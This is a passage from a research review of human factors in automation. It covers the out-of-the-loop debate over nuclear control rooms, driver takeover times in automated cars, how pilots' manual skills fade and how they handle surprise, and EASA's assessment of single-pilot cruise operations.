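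The two sides also disagree about how to measure situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators judged which of eight plant readings had been important. Wickens and colleagues object that someone can know a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The timing is also a problem, because by the end of a scenario a crew may have worked out what it did not understand when the fault occurred. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the questionnaire had detected differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. Those results show that the questionnaire measures something, but it may not be what an operator knows at the moment of a takeover.

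The experiment was also small. With eight crews, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two conditions only if the difference was at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. A moderate negative effect of automation could easily have gone unnoticed. All four scenarios also included a stuck valve, so the crews were probably looking for one after the first.

Jamieson and Skraaning's own data contain a result that favours their critics. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased, with an effect size of 0.20, and they rated cooperation with the system as worse. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that the reported difficulties support the lumberjack effect, but give them little weight because performance did not change. Wickens and colleagues think they deserve more weight because the questions about them came closest to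 what the experiment was about. The ratings also come from about two dozen individual operators, whereas the performance data contain only eight values per condition. However, operators can dislike a system and still handle it just as well.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion. They also rely on another experiment, run at a French simulator in 2002, in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. Most of the participants in that experiment were engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the automated procedures.

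In 2009 Norwegian researchers let automation take a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, with operators stepping in when systems failed. Plant experts picked out 17 episodes in which a crew was probably out of the loop and 127 in which it was not. Jamieson and Skraaning studied the 17 episodes and concluded that they did not show the expected decline in performance. However, the researchers had not varied the amount of automation, so nobody knows how many such episodes a less automated plant would have produced.

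Another study, from 1998, raises doubts about the idea of a degree of automation. Plant experts had classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification by counting and timing the activity of the automatic devices, and found that different formulas could justify almost any answer. A real plant has hundreds of controllers and safety devices that start and stop as conditions change, unlike a laboratory task with one aid that an experimenter can set to "low" or "high".

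Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, also re-examined the four experiments in the meta-analysis that had not used students. Three had measured situation awareness, and all three scored zero, which in this method means only that no difference was statistically significant. One of these experiments had six participants, and another had three in each condition. Groups this small can't show that trained people are immune to the predicted loss of awareness. In a separate study, Tao (2021) did find that loss with highly automated emergency procedures for a nuclear plant, together with good performance and lower workload.

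The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what to conclude when an experiment finds no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning think designers of complex systems should not rely on a prediction that experiments with professionals have failed to confirm. Wickens and colleagues think these experiments don't count against the prediction, because they were too small or tested the wrong kind of failure. Both positions are reasonable, because neither side has an experiment in which a highly automated aid misleads many experienced crews. The results may also be compatible, since the nuclear crews had no competing task, and Parasuraman and colleagues found in their 1993 flight simulation that people monitor well under that condition.

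### What short tasks with students leave out

Experiments in which students learn a task and lose the automation on the same day can show that people lose track of a situation, but they can't test Bainbridge's concern that operators lose their manual skills over years, because the students have no old skills to lose. Even experiments that vary training do so on a small scale. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, for example, gave 120 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training before they monitored a simulated flight.

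Professionals also learn when their equipment is likely to fail. An experienced pilot may expect an automatic system to have trouble in icing conditions and watch it more closely then. In most experiments the automation fails at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when. Students in these experiments therefore probably monitor the automation less well than professionals would monitor a system they know well.

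Other features of laboratory experiments make monitoring look better than it is likely to be at work. The automation usually fails several times in a session, and people who miss the first failure tend to catch later ones. At work, a system may fail only once in five years, so each failure is like a first one for its operator. Participants also know that someone is watching them, and they monitor for only an hour or two.

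The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. That leaves open how much smaller the effect is in experts, which matters when using results from students to design a control room. Researchers at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, addressed this question directly. They ran three large experiments on control-room tasks with novices, then a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator to check the earlier findings.

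## Driving-simulator and test-track experiments on takeover time and quality

When the automation stops, participants in driving experiments return to a skill they have practised for years, unlike the students in most laboratory studies of monitoring, who had no such skill. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, found 129 studies of takeover time published by the end of 2018, 116 of them in 2015 or later.

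### The standard experiment

In a simulator experiment, a participant sits in a real or mock-up car in front of a simulated road. After practising manual driving and learning to switch the automation on and off, they let the car drive itself along a motorway while they read, play a game or do a task the experimenter has set. Some minutes later something blocks the lane, often a crashed or stationary vehicle, and a tone signals a request to take over. The computer records when the participant first brakes or steers deliberately, and how hard the car brakes and swerves afterwards. Experimenters mostly vary the time budget, the participant's activity before the request, the surrounding traffic and the form of the warning.

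The hazard and the request have to appear at the same moment. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, drivers could see the obstacle three seconds before the request, so they could take over early. Zhang and colleagues left out 16 papers with this kind of problem because nobody could tell what the drivers were responding to.

### Five seconds against seven

Gold and colleagues ran an influential version in 2013. In a BMW simulator, 32 of the company's employees, with an average age of 28, let the car drive at up to 120 km/h while they did a visual search task on a screen, with a running score to hold their attention. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a crash, and the tone sounded. Half of the participants were then five seconds from the crash and the other half were seven. Another 17 people drove the same road manually, with no tone.

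The results below leave out four people in the automated group whose attention the crash had already caught.

| Average for each group | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate input after the request | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Time left for the manoeuvre | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |
| First braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Highest acceleration, after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
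| Highest acceleration, when driving by hand throughout | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given seven seconds to take over instead of five spent about 0.8 seconds of the extra time before acting and 1.2 seconds on the manoeuvre. In the five-second group, three drivers stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Gold and colleagues concluded that people with less time react faster but worse.

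The data support only part of that conclusion. The difference in acceleration between the five-second and seven-second groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42), with 15 people in one group and 13 in the other. The difference from manual driving was much clearer, with people who had been out of the loop braking or swerving two to three times as hard as manual drivers.

Lost time doesn't fully explain that contrast. The automated group with seven seconds had 4.1 seconds left when they acted. The manual drivers with five seconds had about 3.8 seconds left, excluding one who reacted before the crash was visible, yet they manoeuvred about half as hard. This is probably because they already knew where they were and what was around them, as the theory of situation awareness predicts. Only five manual drivers had the five-second budget, so the comparison rests on very little data.

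### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Gold and colleagues interpret braking in this situation as a sign that the driver had too little time. A driver who can't yet decide whether to change lanes brakes to gain time, so early braking may reflect confusion as much as alertness.

Takeover time alone can make a dangerous response look better than a safe one. In a hypothetical case, two drivers travelling at 120 km/h receive the same takeover request. The first brakes at 7 m/s² after 1.5 seconds, with another car following 40 metres behind at the same speed. The driver of that car also takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. Both cars have the same braking distance, so the gap would have to be at least 33.3 m/s × 1.5 s = 50 metres to avoid a collision, and the following car hits the one in front. The second driver takes three seconds, twice as long, but checks the mirror and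 the blind spot and moves into an empty lane.

Zhang and colleagues likewise warn, on statistical grounds, that short takeover times occur mostly in urgent situations, where crashes are also most likely. Several experiments with short time budgets or heavy mental workload found reactions that were fast but dangerously violent.

### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

Drivers can also fail to act while looking straight at the hazard. Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this with real cars on a track. Participants supervised a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour as it followed another vehicle. The lead vehicle then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation failed silently, so the car did not avoid the object. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers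 also received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed with their eyes on the object.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectations. After the car had handled everything for half an hour, some drivers apparently assumed it would handle this situation too and did not realize in time that they had to act. This is closer to surprise than to a lapse of attention. The experiment is realistic in this respect, because a good system also drives for long periods without fault on real roads. However, the finding concerns Level 2 supervision. A takeover request would have alerted these drivers that the car could not handle the situation, and the experiment can't show how many of them would then have braked.

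The result makes eye-tracking evidence harder to use, because more than a quarter of the drivers on this track looked at the road without understanding the situation.

### How long steering takes to settle

Takeover time is measured only up to the driver's first deliberate input, when control is often still unsteady. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) followed drivers in a University of Leeds simulator for a minute after the automation switched off. The drivers were experienced, aged 28 to 67, and already knew the automation from two earlier studies. In one drive, the automation switched off after every six minutes of use, and in another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. Each time, the driver steered by hand for at least a minute before the automation came back.

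In both drives, people took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. At 70 mph, the speed limit on the simulated road, a car covers 1.1 to 1.25 kilometres in that time. In the study by Kuehn and colleagues, nearly all the Tetris players had checked their mirror and speed within 15 seconds, so drivers may complete the checks that researchers usually count long before their steering is back to normal.

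Nothing blocked the road when the automation switched off in these drives, and an unsteady car is not necessarily dangerous. In the six-minute drive, the standard deviation of lane position was only 0.27 metres. In the other drive it was 0.51 metres, but it varied so much between people that a few probably drifted a long way.

After about ten seconds, steering was steadier in the drive where the automation switched off at fixed intervals. Merat and colleagues conclude that people regain control better when they expect the switch-off. But in the other drive the automation switched off when the driver was looking away, so distraction could explain the difference just as well. Averaged over the whole manual stretch, the drives differed significantly only in speed, with drivers going more slowly after a switch-off they could not predict. The analysis covers 37 of 46 drivers, although the paper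 reports missing data for 12, which would leave 34.

By the third switch-off, about half of the drivers had also learned to keep the automation on by holding their heads and eyes towards the road. This result was useful to designers of driver monitoring, but Victor and colleagues later showed that having eyes on the road may be little guarantee of a safe response.

### Takeovers without a deadline

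Most experiments involve an emergency. EE World Online's *Over to You, Automation* (2017) describes one that did not, in which Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton measured how long people take to resume control. Twenty-six people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulator at 70 mph in normal motorway traffic, with and without a distracting task. Requests came every 30 to 45 seconds. According to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, and took longer when they had been doing the other task. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

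Someone who takes 25 seconds with no deadline could presumably have acted faster. Zhang and colleagues apply Heikki Summala's distinction from ordinary braking between how quickly drivers can respond and how quickly they are motivated to. With time to spare, people check their mirrors and adjust their seat before they take over. The extremes in the literature fit this distinction. Drivers took 0.87 seconds on average when they had to brake for a bright red stop sign, and 19.8 seconds when the car gave them a 60-second countdown.

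Takeover times measured without urgency therefore reflect a pace that people find comfortable, while those measured in urgent situations are closer to the fastest people can manage. Designers need both figures, because a time budget that is only just long enough for people to take over forces every driver to hurry.

### What shortens or lengthens takeover time

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies produced 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds. Each average describes a group of people in one experimental condition, so some individual drivers were faster, and others slower, than the range suggests.

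Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. They first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which comes closest to showing cause and effect. They then correlated conditions with takeover times across all experiments. This uses more data but can mislead. For example, takeover times were shorter in situations that called for a complicated response, probably because experimenters had also made those situations more urgent. Finally, they fitted a statistical model that accounts for differences between studies and for several conditions at once.

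The table shows the differences within each experiment and, where the model covered the same condition, the model's estimate. The model's baseline is a typical case of conditional automation, with an urgent hazard, a warning sound, a visual task on a fixed screen and no relevant traffic. The average takeover time in this case is 2.15 seconds.

| Change in conditions | Difference within experiments | Difference in the model |
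|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget, or low instead of high urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device, compared with no task | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | not included |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s | not included |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s (five or fewer studies) | −0.51 s |
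| Other traffic to take into account | +0.49 s (five or fewer studies) | +0.43 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s (five or fewer studies) | not included |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s (five or fewer studies) | not included |

The model estimates the logarithm of takeover time, so conditions multiply. A handheld device lengthens the time by a factor of 1.26 and relevant traffic by 1.20. For a driver with both,

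2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.2 seconds.

This is one reason the two estimates for a handheld device differ. The model's estimate is for an urgent situation, where all drivers take over quickly, so a 26 percent increase adds little time.

The device a driver is using seems to affect takeover time more than the distraction does. Auditory or mentally demanding tasks had no clear effect on average takeover time, and a visual task on a fixed screen had a small one. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms from the task to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the request. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices where a takeover could be urgent. However, their analysis did not measure takeover quality, and a mental task could make the manoeuvre worse even if it leaves the hands free to act at once.

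Age had no consistent effect, even though some experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older people are slower in simple reaction tests, but they may respond to a request more promptly than they need to, or become less absorbed in the other task. Simulator quality had no significant effect either.

On average, drivers take much longer to take over when they have a larger time budget, but some experiments don't show this effect. Zhang and colleagues cite Eriksson and Stanton's review of 25 studies, in which average takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Among the experiments that Liang and colleagues list, one by Huang and Pitts found almost the same takeover time with a budget of 4 seconds as with 7 (1.75 and 1.79 seconds), and one by Clark and Feng found slightly shorter times with the longer budget.

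### How many drivers are too slow

Averages don't show how many people would run out of time. An invented example does, if takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. Suppose that the median is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5. The share of drivers who need longer than t seconds is then the part of the standard bell curve above

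z = ln(t / 2.5) / 0.5.

If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, about 2 percent of takeovers last longer than seven seconds (z = ln(2.8) / 0.5 = 2.06). If a handheld task doubles the median to five seconds, 25 percent do (z = 0.67).

| Invented case | Longer than 5 s | Longer than 7 s | Longer than 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
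| Median 2.5 s | 8% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Handheld task, median 5 s | 50% | 25% | 8% |

Doubling the median takeover time multiplies the share of drivers who take longer than ten seconds by almost 30. A change that looks modest for the typical driver can therefore be very large for the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash.

Doubling the mean takeover time overstates the effect of handheld devices in the experiments. If the task instead adds 1.33 seconds to the mean, as in the within-study comparisons, about 10 percent of drivers take longer than seven seconds, still roughly five times as many as without the task. About 2 percent take longer than ten seconds, roughly eight times as many.

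The assumed spread is realistic, at least on average. Zhang and colleagues found the mean was 1.123 times the median in 14 studies that reported both. A log-normal distribution has that ratio when the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.48. Some experiments found less variation. If the standard deviation were 0.35, only about 0.2 percent of drivers in the first case would need more than seven seconds.

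The curve is least reliable for the longest takeover times. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may come from takeover times beyond the 99.999th percentile, for example because the driver is asleep. Researchers can't observe such cases in an experiment with 20 participants, and a smooth curve fitted to data from alert people won't predict them. Zhang and colleagues therefore decline to recommend any time budget as safe.

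### The inverted U

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and listed 11 example studies whose recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. The studies used different speeds, tasks and definitions of success, so some disagreement is expected. One study they cite found that seven seconds suits speeds of 100 to 130 km/h but is too long at 80 km/h.

Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. If the budget is much shorter than the takeover time, drivers overreact or crash. A longer budget gives them time to understand the situation and act smoothly, so outcomes improve up to a peak. Beyond the peak, outcomes decline gently, because a long handover is inefficient and drivers may not take a very early request seriously. The budget at which outcomes peak depends on the driver and the situation. Someone who needs more time to take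 over probably also needs more time for the manoeuvre.

The rising side of this curve has good support. Besides the experiment by Gold and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues cite a review of 11 studies, which found that takeovers were better when time budgets were longer and that less than seven seconds was not enough for a fully distracted driver.

The falling side of the curve is mostly conjecture so far. Liang and colleagues describe the relation as qualitative, have not fitted it to data and call for experiments to test it. In 8 of the 11 studies they list, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so those experiments could hardly have found a peak. In one of the other three, researchers tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable. Liang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that safety levels off, rather than declines, at very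 long budgets.

The shape of the curve also depends on how a good outcome is defined. Liang and colleagues include comfort and efficiency as well as safety, and they expect a long budget mainly to reduce efficiency and worsen the driver's experience. Yet older drivers in one study preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15. If comfort can still be improving at 45 seconds, the peak may lie far beyond the budgets that most experiments have tried, at least for some people.

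Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from recommended time budgets and found an average buffer of 6.0 seconds beyond an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The buffer is weak evidence for an optimum because it partly reflects which budgets the experimenters chose to test. Still, the recommended budgets are usually several times the average takeover time, which also gives many slower drivers enough time.

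### Newer experiments on the hazard itself

Recent work has begun to vary the hazard as well as the driver's distraction. In *When Context Dominates*, 38 drivers (average age 28) each took over six times in a simulator. In half of the takeovers, a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped there, and in the other half a stopped or crashed car blocked a lane. Before each takeover request, the drivers either had no other task, held a conversation, or did a memory test in which they compared each item they heard with the one two places earlier.

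The type of hazard made more difference than the task. Drivers took longer to get past the pedestrian than the crashed car, and varied more in how they did it. The small effect of the tasks is consistent with the meta-analysis, since both tasks left the drivers' eyes and hands free. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about drivers who are texting.

The researchers measured the time from the first control input until the driver had stopped or passed the hazard, which is the duration of the manoeuvre and excludes the takeover time. A longer manoeuvre is not necessarily worse, because a careful driver may wait to see what a pedestrian does. The simulator also recorded the car's motion only once a second, too coarsely to detect a difference of a few tenths of a second between tasks. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the standard experiment. Much of what researchers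 know about takeovers comes from tests with a stationary obstacle on a motorway, and a moving hazard may demand a different kind of judgement.

### How far the results apply to real driving

Participants in these experiments expect something to happen. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers received a request at least every 45 seconds, and in 92 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis, the same people went through several conditions. Because drivers take over about one second faster the second time than the first, the overall average of 2.72 seconds probably underestimates how long a driver who hasn't received a request for months would take.

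The drives are also short. Gold and colleagues waited about 14 minutes before the takeover request, and Victor and colleagues about 30. Boredom, drowsiness and trust may build up over longer journeys and weeks of use. Zhang and colleagues could not test the effect of time spent in automated driving, because many papers did not report that time.

Drivers face no danger in a simulator and little on a test track, so they may see less reason to hurry, which would make the measured times too long. The error from expectation runs in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which is larger. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Test drivers on public roads had shorter takeover times, but this doesn't show which error is larger, because those drivers are trained and know they are testing a machine.

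Published averages of takeover time leave out some of the worst cases, because a driver who never responds has no takeover time to include.

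## Simulator experiments with pilots and control-room crews

Airlines choose their pilots, train them and keep retraining them, which nobody can do with ordinary drivers. NASA's *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit*, a slide deck that ends with lessons for automated cars, lists this among the reasons flying is so safe. It also lists standard procedures, a second pilot, air traffic control, wide margins that give crews time to think, and luck. In a simulator, researchers can remove some of these protections and see how well pilots manage without them.

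### Which flying skills fade

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of which steps remained. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in airline pilots, who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation.

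In one experiment, 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (abandoned landings) at an airport that was new to most of them. A professional pilot in the other seat did the routine tasks they asked for but was told not to point out mistakes or suggest solutions.

The pilots flew by hand fairly well. During arrivals without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls, they left the assigned course once in 48 assignments. They strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases, against 1 of 48 with the autopilot on, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all these aids switched off. They had more trouble during missed approaches, which are busy. There they missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots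 in 12 of 32 cases in one of the two hand-flown conditions and in 2 of 32 in the other. (The paper's table and text disagree about which was worse.)

Casner and colleagues then took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Only one made no significant errors. All but one could tune a beacon and all but one could fly to it, so the others still knew how the equipment worked, but they struggled to keep up with the flight. Four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend to it. Seven misidentified the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and three went below the minimum height for the approach.

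About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56, or about 30 percent of the variation). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had lost navigation skill because they stopped following the route while the computer handled it. The correlation, based on 16 pilots, is equally consistent with absent-minded pilots making more mistakes whatever their habits. The researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost.

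The finding that hand-flying skill lasts applies to pilots who once learned it thoroughly, as all of these pilots had. Casner and colleagues warn that the result may not hold if airlines cut back on basic training. Bainbridge had a similar worry about operators who never worked a plant by hand.

### Noticing a fault and following it anyway

In the same sessions, the researchers switched off the system that alerts pilots to instrument failures and introduced three faults. The faults triggered no alerts, but the pilots could see the odd readings.

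| Fault | Remarked that something was wrong | Compared other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude |
| The pilot's heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

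The pilots detected almost every fault, but this helped them little. Twelve pilots said something was wrong with the altitude reading and then flew by the faulty altimeter, although a working one was in view. The airspeed fault was harder because no instrument in the cockpit showed the true speed. When the stall warning first went off, 14 pilots correctly lowered the nose, but only five added power. Half of the pilots went on to trigger the warning between 4 and 13 times.

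The drivers in Victor and colleagues' track experiment who looked at an obstacle and still hit it had a similar problem. The pilots had got further, since they knew something was wrong, but many still did not work out what control input to make next.

Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings at their airline handled the faults no better than the rest. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment that may explain this. Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 active 747 pilots emergencies in the form they knew from training, and all 18 responded correctly. When the same emergencies came in forms that differed from the usual drill, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

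So the pilots knew the right response and could carry it out, but had trouble recognising when to use it. Geven attributes this to drills that leave out recognition, because everyone in the simulator knows which emergency is coming. According to the NASA slides, airlines also practise each abnormal event using a single example. However, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of surprise, because the unfamiliar versions were also less expected and the researchers did not report checking how surprised the pilots were.

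General experience may help less than one would hope. A research report for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2018), cites a study in which pilots met unexpected events in a Learjet adapted to behave like other aircraft. Pilots who knew a great deal about flying did not cope significantly better or worse than others. Good judgement, measured as skill in predicting an event's consequences, did help, even among pilots who knew less.

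### Surprise and stall recovery

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To recover, the pilot has to push the nose down first, even though the aircraft may already be dropping. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether surprise disrupts this procedure.

Twenty airline pilots, with an average of about 7,000 flying hours, flew a moving simulator. After a briefing they practised eight recoveries, four of them from stalls. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not, in an order that varied between pilots. In both cases, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator adjusted the trim to raise the nose without the pilots' knowledge.

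To make the second stall a surprise, the researchers told the pilots that the stall exercises were over and that the next part concerned illusions of movement. Just as the wind began, an experimenter asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale next to the throttle, so they looked away from the instruments. On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 for this stall and 1.4 for the one they expected.

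| | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to the first control input | 2.02 s | 4.12 s |
| Switched off the automatic throttle in good time | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down firmly and long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer of the four criteria when surprised, and none met more. The extra two seconds are hard to interpret because the pilots were looking at the sickness scale when the trouble started. Landman and colleagues acknowledge this and rely mainly on how well pilots followed the procedure. But the delay could have affected that too. An aircraft left in a stall for longer may drop a wing, and a pilot who corrects the roll while pushing the nose down fails the second criterion. This happened in the one unexpected stall plotted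 in detail in the paper. Distraction may therefore explain some of the fall from 16 pilots to 6, although it does not obviously explain why so few used the trim.

The practical harm was small. Surprised pilots lost an average of 1,693 feet, compared with 1,508 when they expected the stall, but everyone recovered and nobody came near a critical safety limit. The pilots rated their anxiety about the same in both conditions, so the experiment provides little evidence about surprise combined with real fear. They were also not fully proficient to begin with, since half of them failed to hold the nose down properly even when they knew the stall was coming. Longer training might have made the procedure harder to disrupt.

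*Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, published by the American aviation regulator, reports similar behaviour. In one scenario, fewer than a quarter of airline pilots strictly followed a recovery procedure they had just been briefed on, and fewer than half kept the nose down until the warning stopped. The study had no comparison group that expected the stall, so it is unclear how much of this was due to surprise. In *Test pilot and airline pilot differences in facing unexpected events*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared how the two groups responded to wind shear (an abrupt change of wind) and false airspeed readings. They concluded that airline pilots still need to practise flying by hand, and that better reactions to unannounced faults could make flights safer.

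According to EASA, startle can interrupt a complicated manual task for up to ten seconds, and surprise usually lasts longer than startle. A crew at cruising altitude can generally lose ten seconds without danger. In a car travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway, the same delay would use up one of the longer time budgets that designers allow for a handover.

Surprise is an ordinary part of flying. EASA's report cites a review of incident and accident records in which surprise made the situation worse in 72 percent of the accidents and in 70 percent of the flights that continued normally. Because the shares are nearly the same, surprise alone does not explain why some flights crashed and others did not. The rest of the crew, the aircraft's height and the time available presumably matter a good deal.

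### How long a sleeping pilot needs

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), in which one pilot flies the cruise phase of a long flight alone while the other sleeps. If something goes wrong, the lone pilot must take over from the automation and bring in a colleague who has just woken up. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assessed for EASA whether this could be as safe as having two pilots on duty.

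People who have just woken up think slowly and feel disoriented, a state called sleep inertia. Earlier research suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes. European guidance limits naps in the cockpit to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes for recovery, during which the pilot should not have control of the aircraft, and then a briefing. The manufacturers' plan would leave one pilot alone for much longer, 120 to 150 minutes at a time.

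The project tested pilots woken from sleep in an Airbus A320 simulator in Germany. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) says the crews arrived at three in the morning and began flying at six. Half an hour later, the first officer could sleep in the cockpit with ear plugs, a blanket and a mask while the captain flew alone. Electrodes recorded the first officer's brain activity.

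For three crews, air traffic control announced 67 minutes later that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes after that. Two other crews completed the planned 150 minutes. For them, the closure was announced 37 minutes after the first officer returned to duty, and the engine fire came at 40 minutes. Those first officers had slept 99 minutes on average.

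The crews with a newly woken pilot completed the fire actions about as quickly as the others. In one of these three crews, however, the first officer did not consider himself fit to act, so the captain did everything alone, which took more effort.

An experiment with three crews is very little evidence that sleep inertia is harmless. The researchers had wanted ten crews to fly both versions, but recruitment proved difficult. If sleep inertia seriously slowed half of all crews, there would be a one in eight chance (0.5³) that none of the three was affected. The captain, who was awake, could also keep the speed scores up by compensating for a slow colleague. A fire that needed both pilots at once, or a captain who had fallen ill, would be a harder test of the pilot who had just woken.

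The crews also said it was difficult to work together again after an early waking, partly because the first officer had been out of the loop for so long. A set procedure for the briefing might have helped, but the researchers had not given them one. Even so, a briefing takes time and attention, and here the person giving it is also the only one dealing with the fault.

A further experiment, reported by Rutten, Zon and Roelen, used an A350 simulator to examine faults during single-pilot cruise. Most participants had trouble keeping to the recovery period, when a newly woken pilot is meant to wait before joining in decisions. Several called a fixed period artificial and thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to stay out of them. A rule that imposes this wait is therefore likely to fail in the emergencies that require waking the resting pilot.

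Airlines have long experience of pilots sleeping on board, since the longest flights carry extra pilots who take turns. But two pilots usually stay at the controls while a third rests, and Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* that data from those flights can't predict how boredom or sleep inertia would affect alertness under the new plan.

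The agency's final report, published in June 2025, concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", as quoted in African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. This applies even to flights with two pilots for take-off and landing. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main unsolved risks as pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the lack of a colleague to check decisions.

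That headline goes further than the researchers, who concluded that nobody had shown the plan to be as safe but did not show that it was more dangerous. They could not judge the manufacturers' remedies for several risks because the manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to support the briefings. According to AFM.aero, the conclusion had effectively halted work on new rules by September 2025, and large airliners in Europe still needed two pilots. The international pilots' federation welcomed the result but called it "not a final verdict" in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*.

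### Sharing the work in cockpits and control rooms

Most airliner crews have someone awake to help. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, list what a second pilot adds, including sharing the workload, handling emergencies and watching the instruments. They also studied 14 accidents in which crews prevented the worst outcome, often by departing from a checklist that did not fit the situation or by improvising a solution. They chose accidents that ended comparatively well, so the sample does not show how often crews manage this.

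The copilot in the 2014 experiment stayed silent. Some of the 12 pilots who followed a faulty altimeter would probably have corrected themselves if a colleague had spoken up, so the results may overstate the danger in a normal crew. They are closer to what a pilot alone during cruise would face. However, a second pilot is not a fully independent check, because both pilots have had the same briefing and may share the same mistaken expectation.

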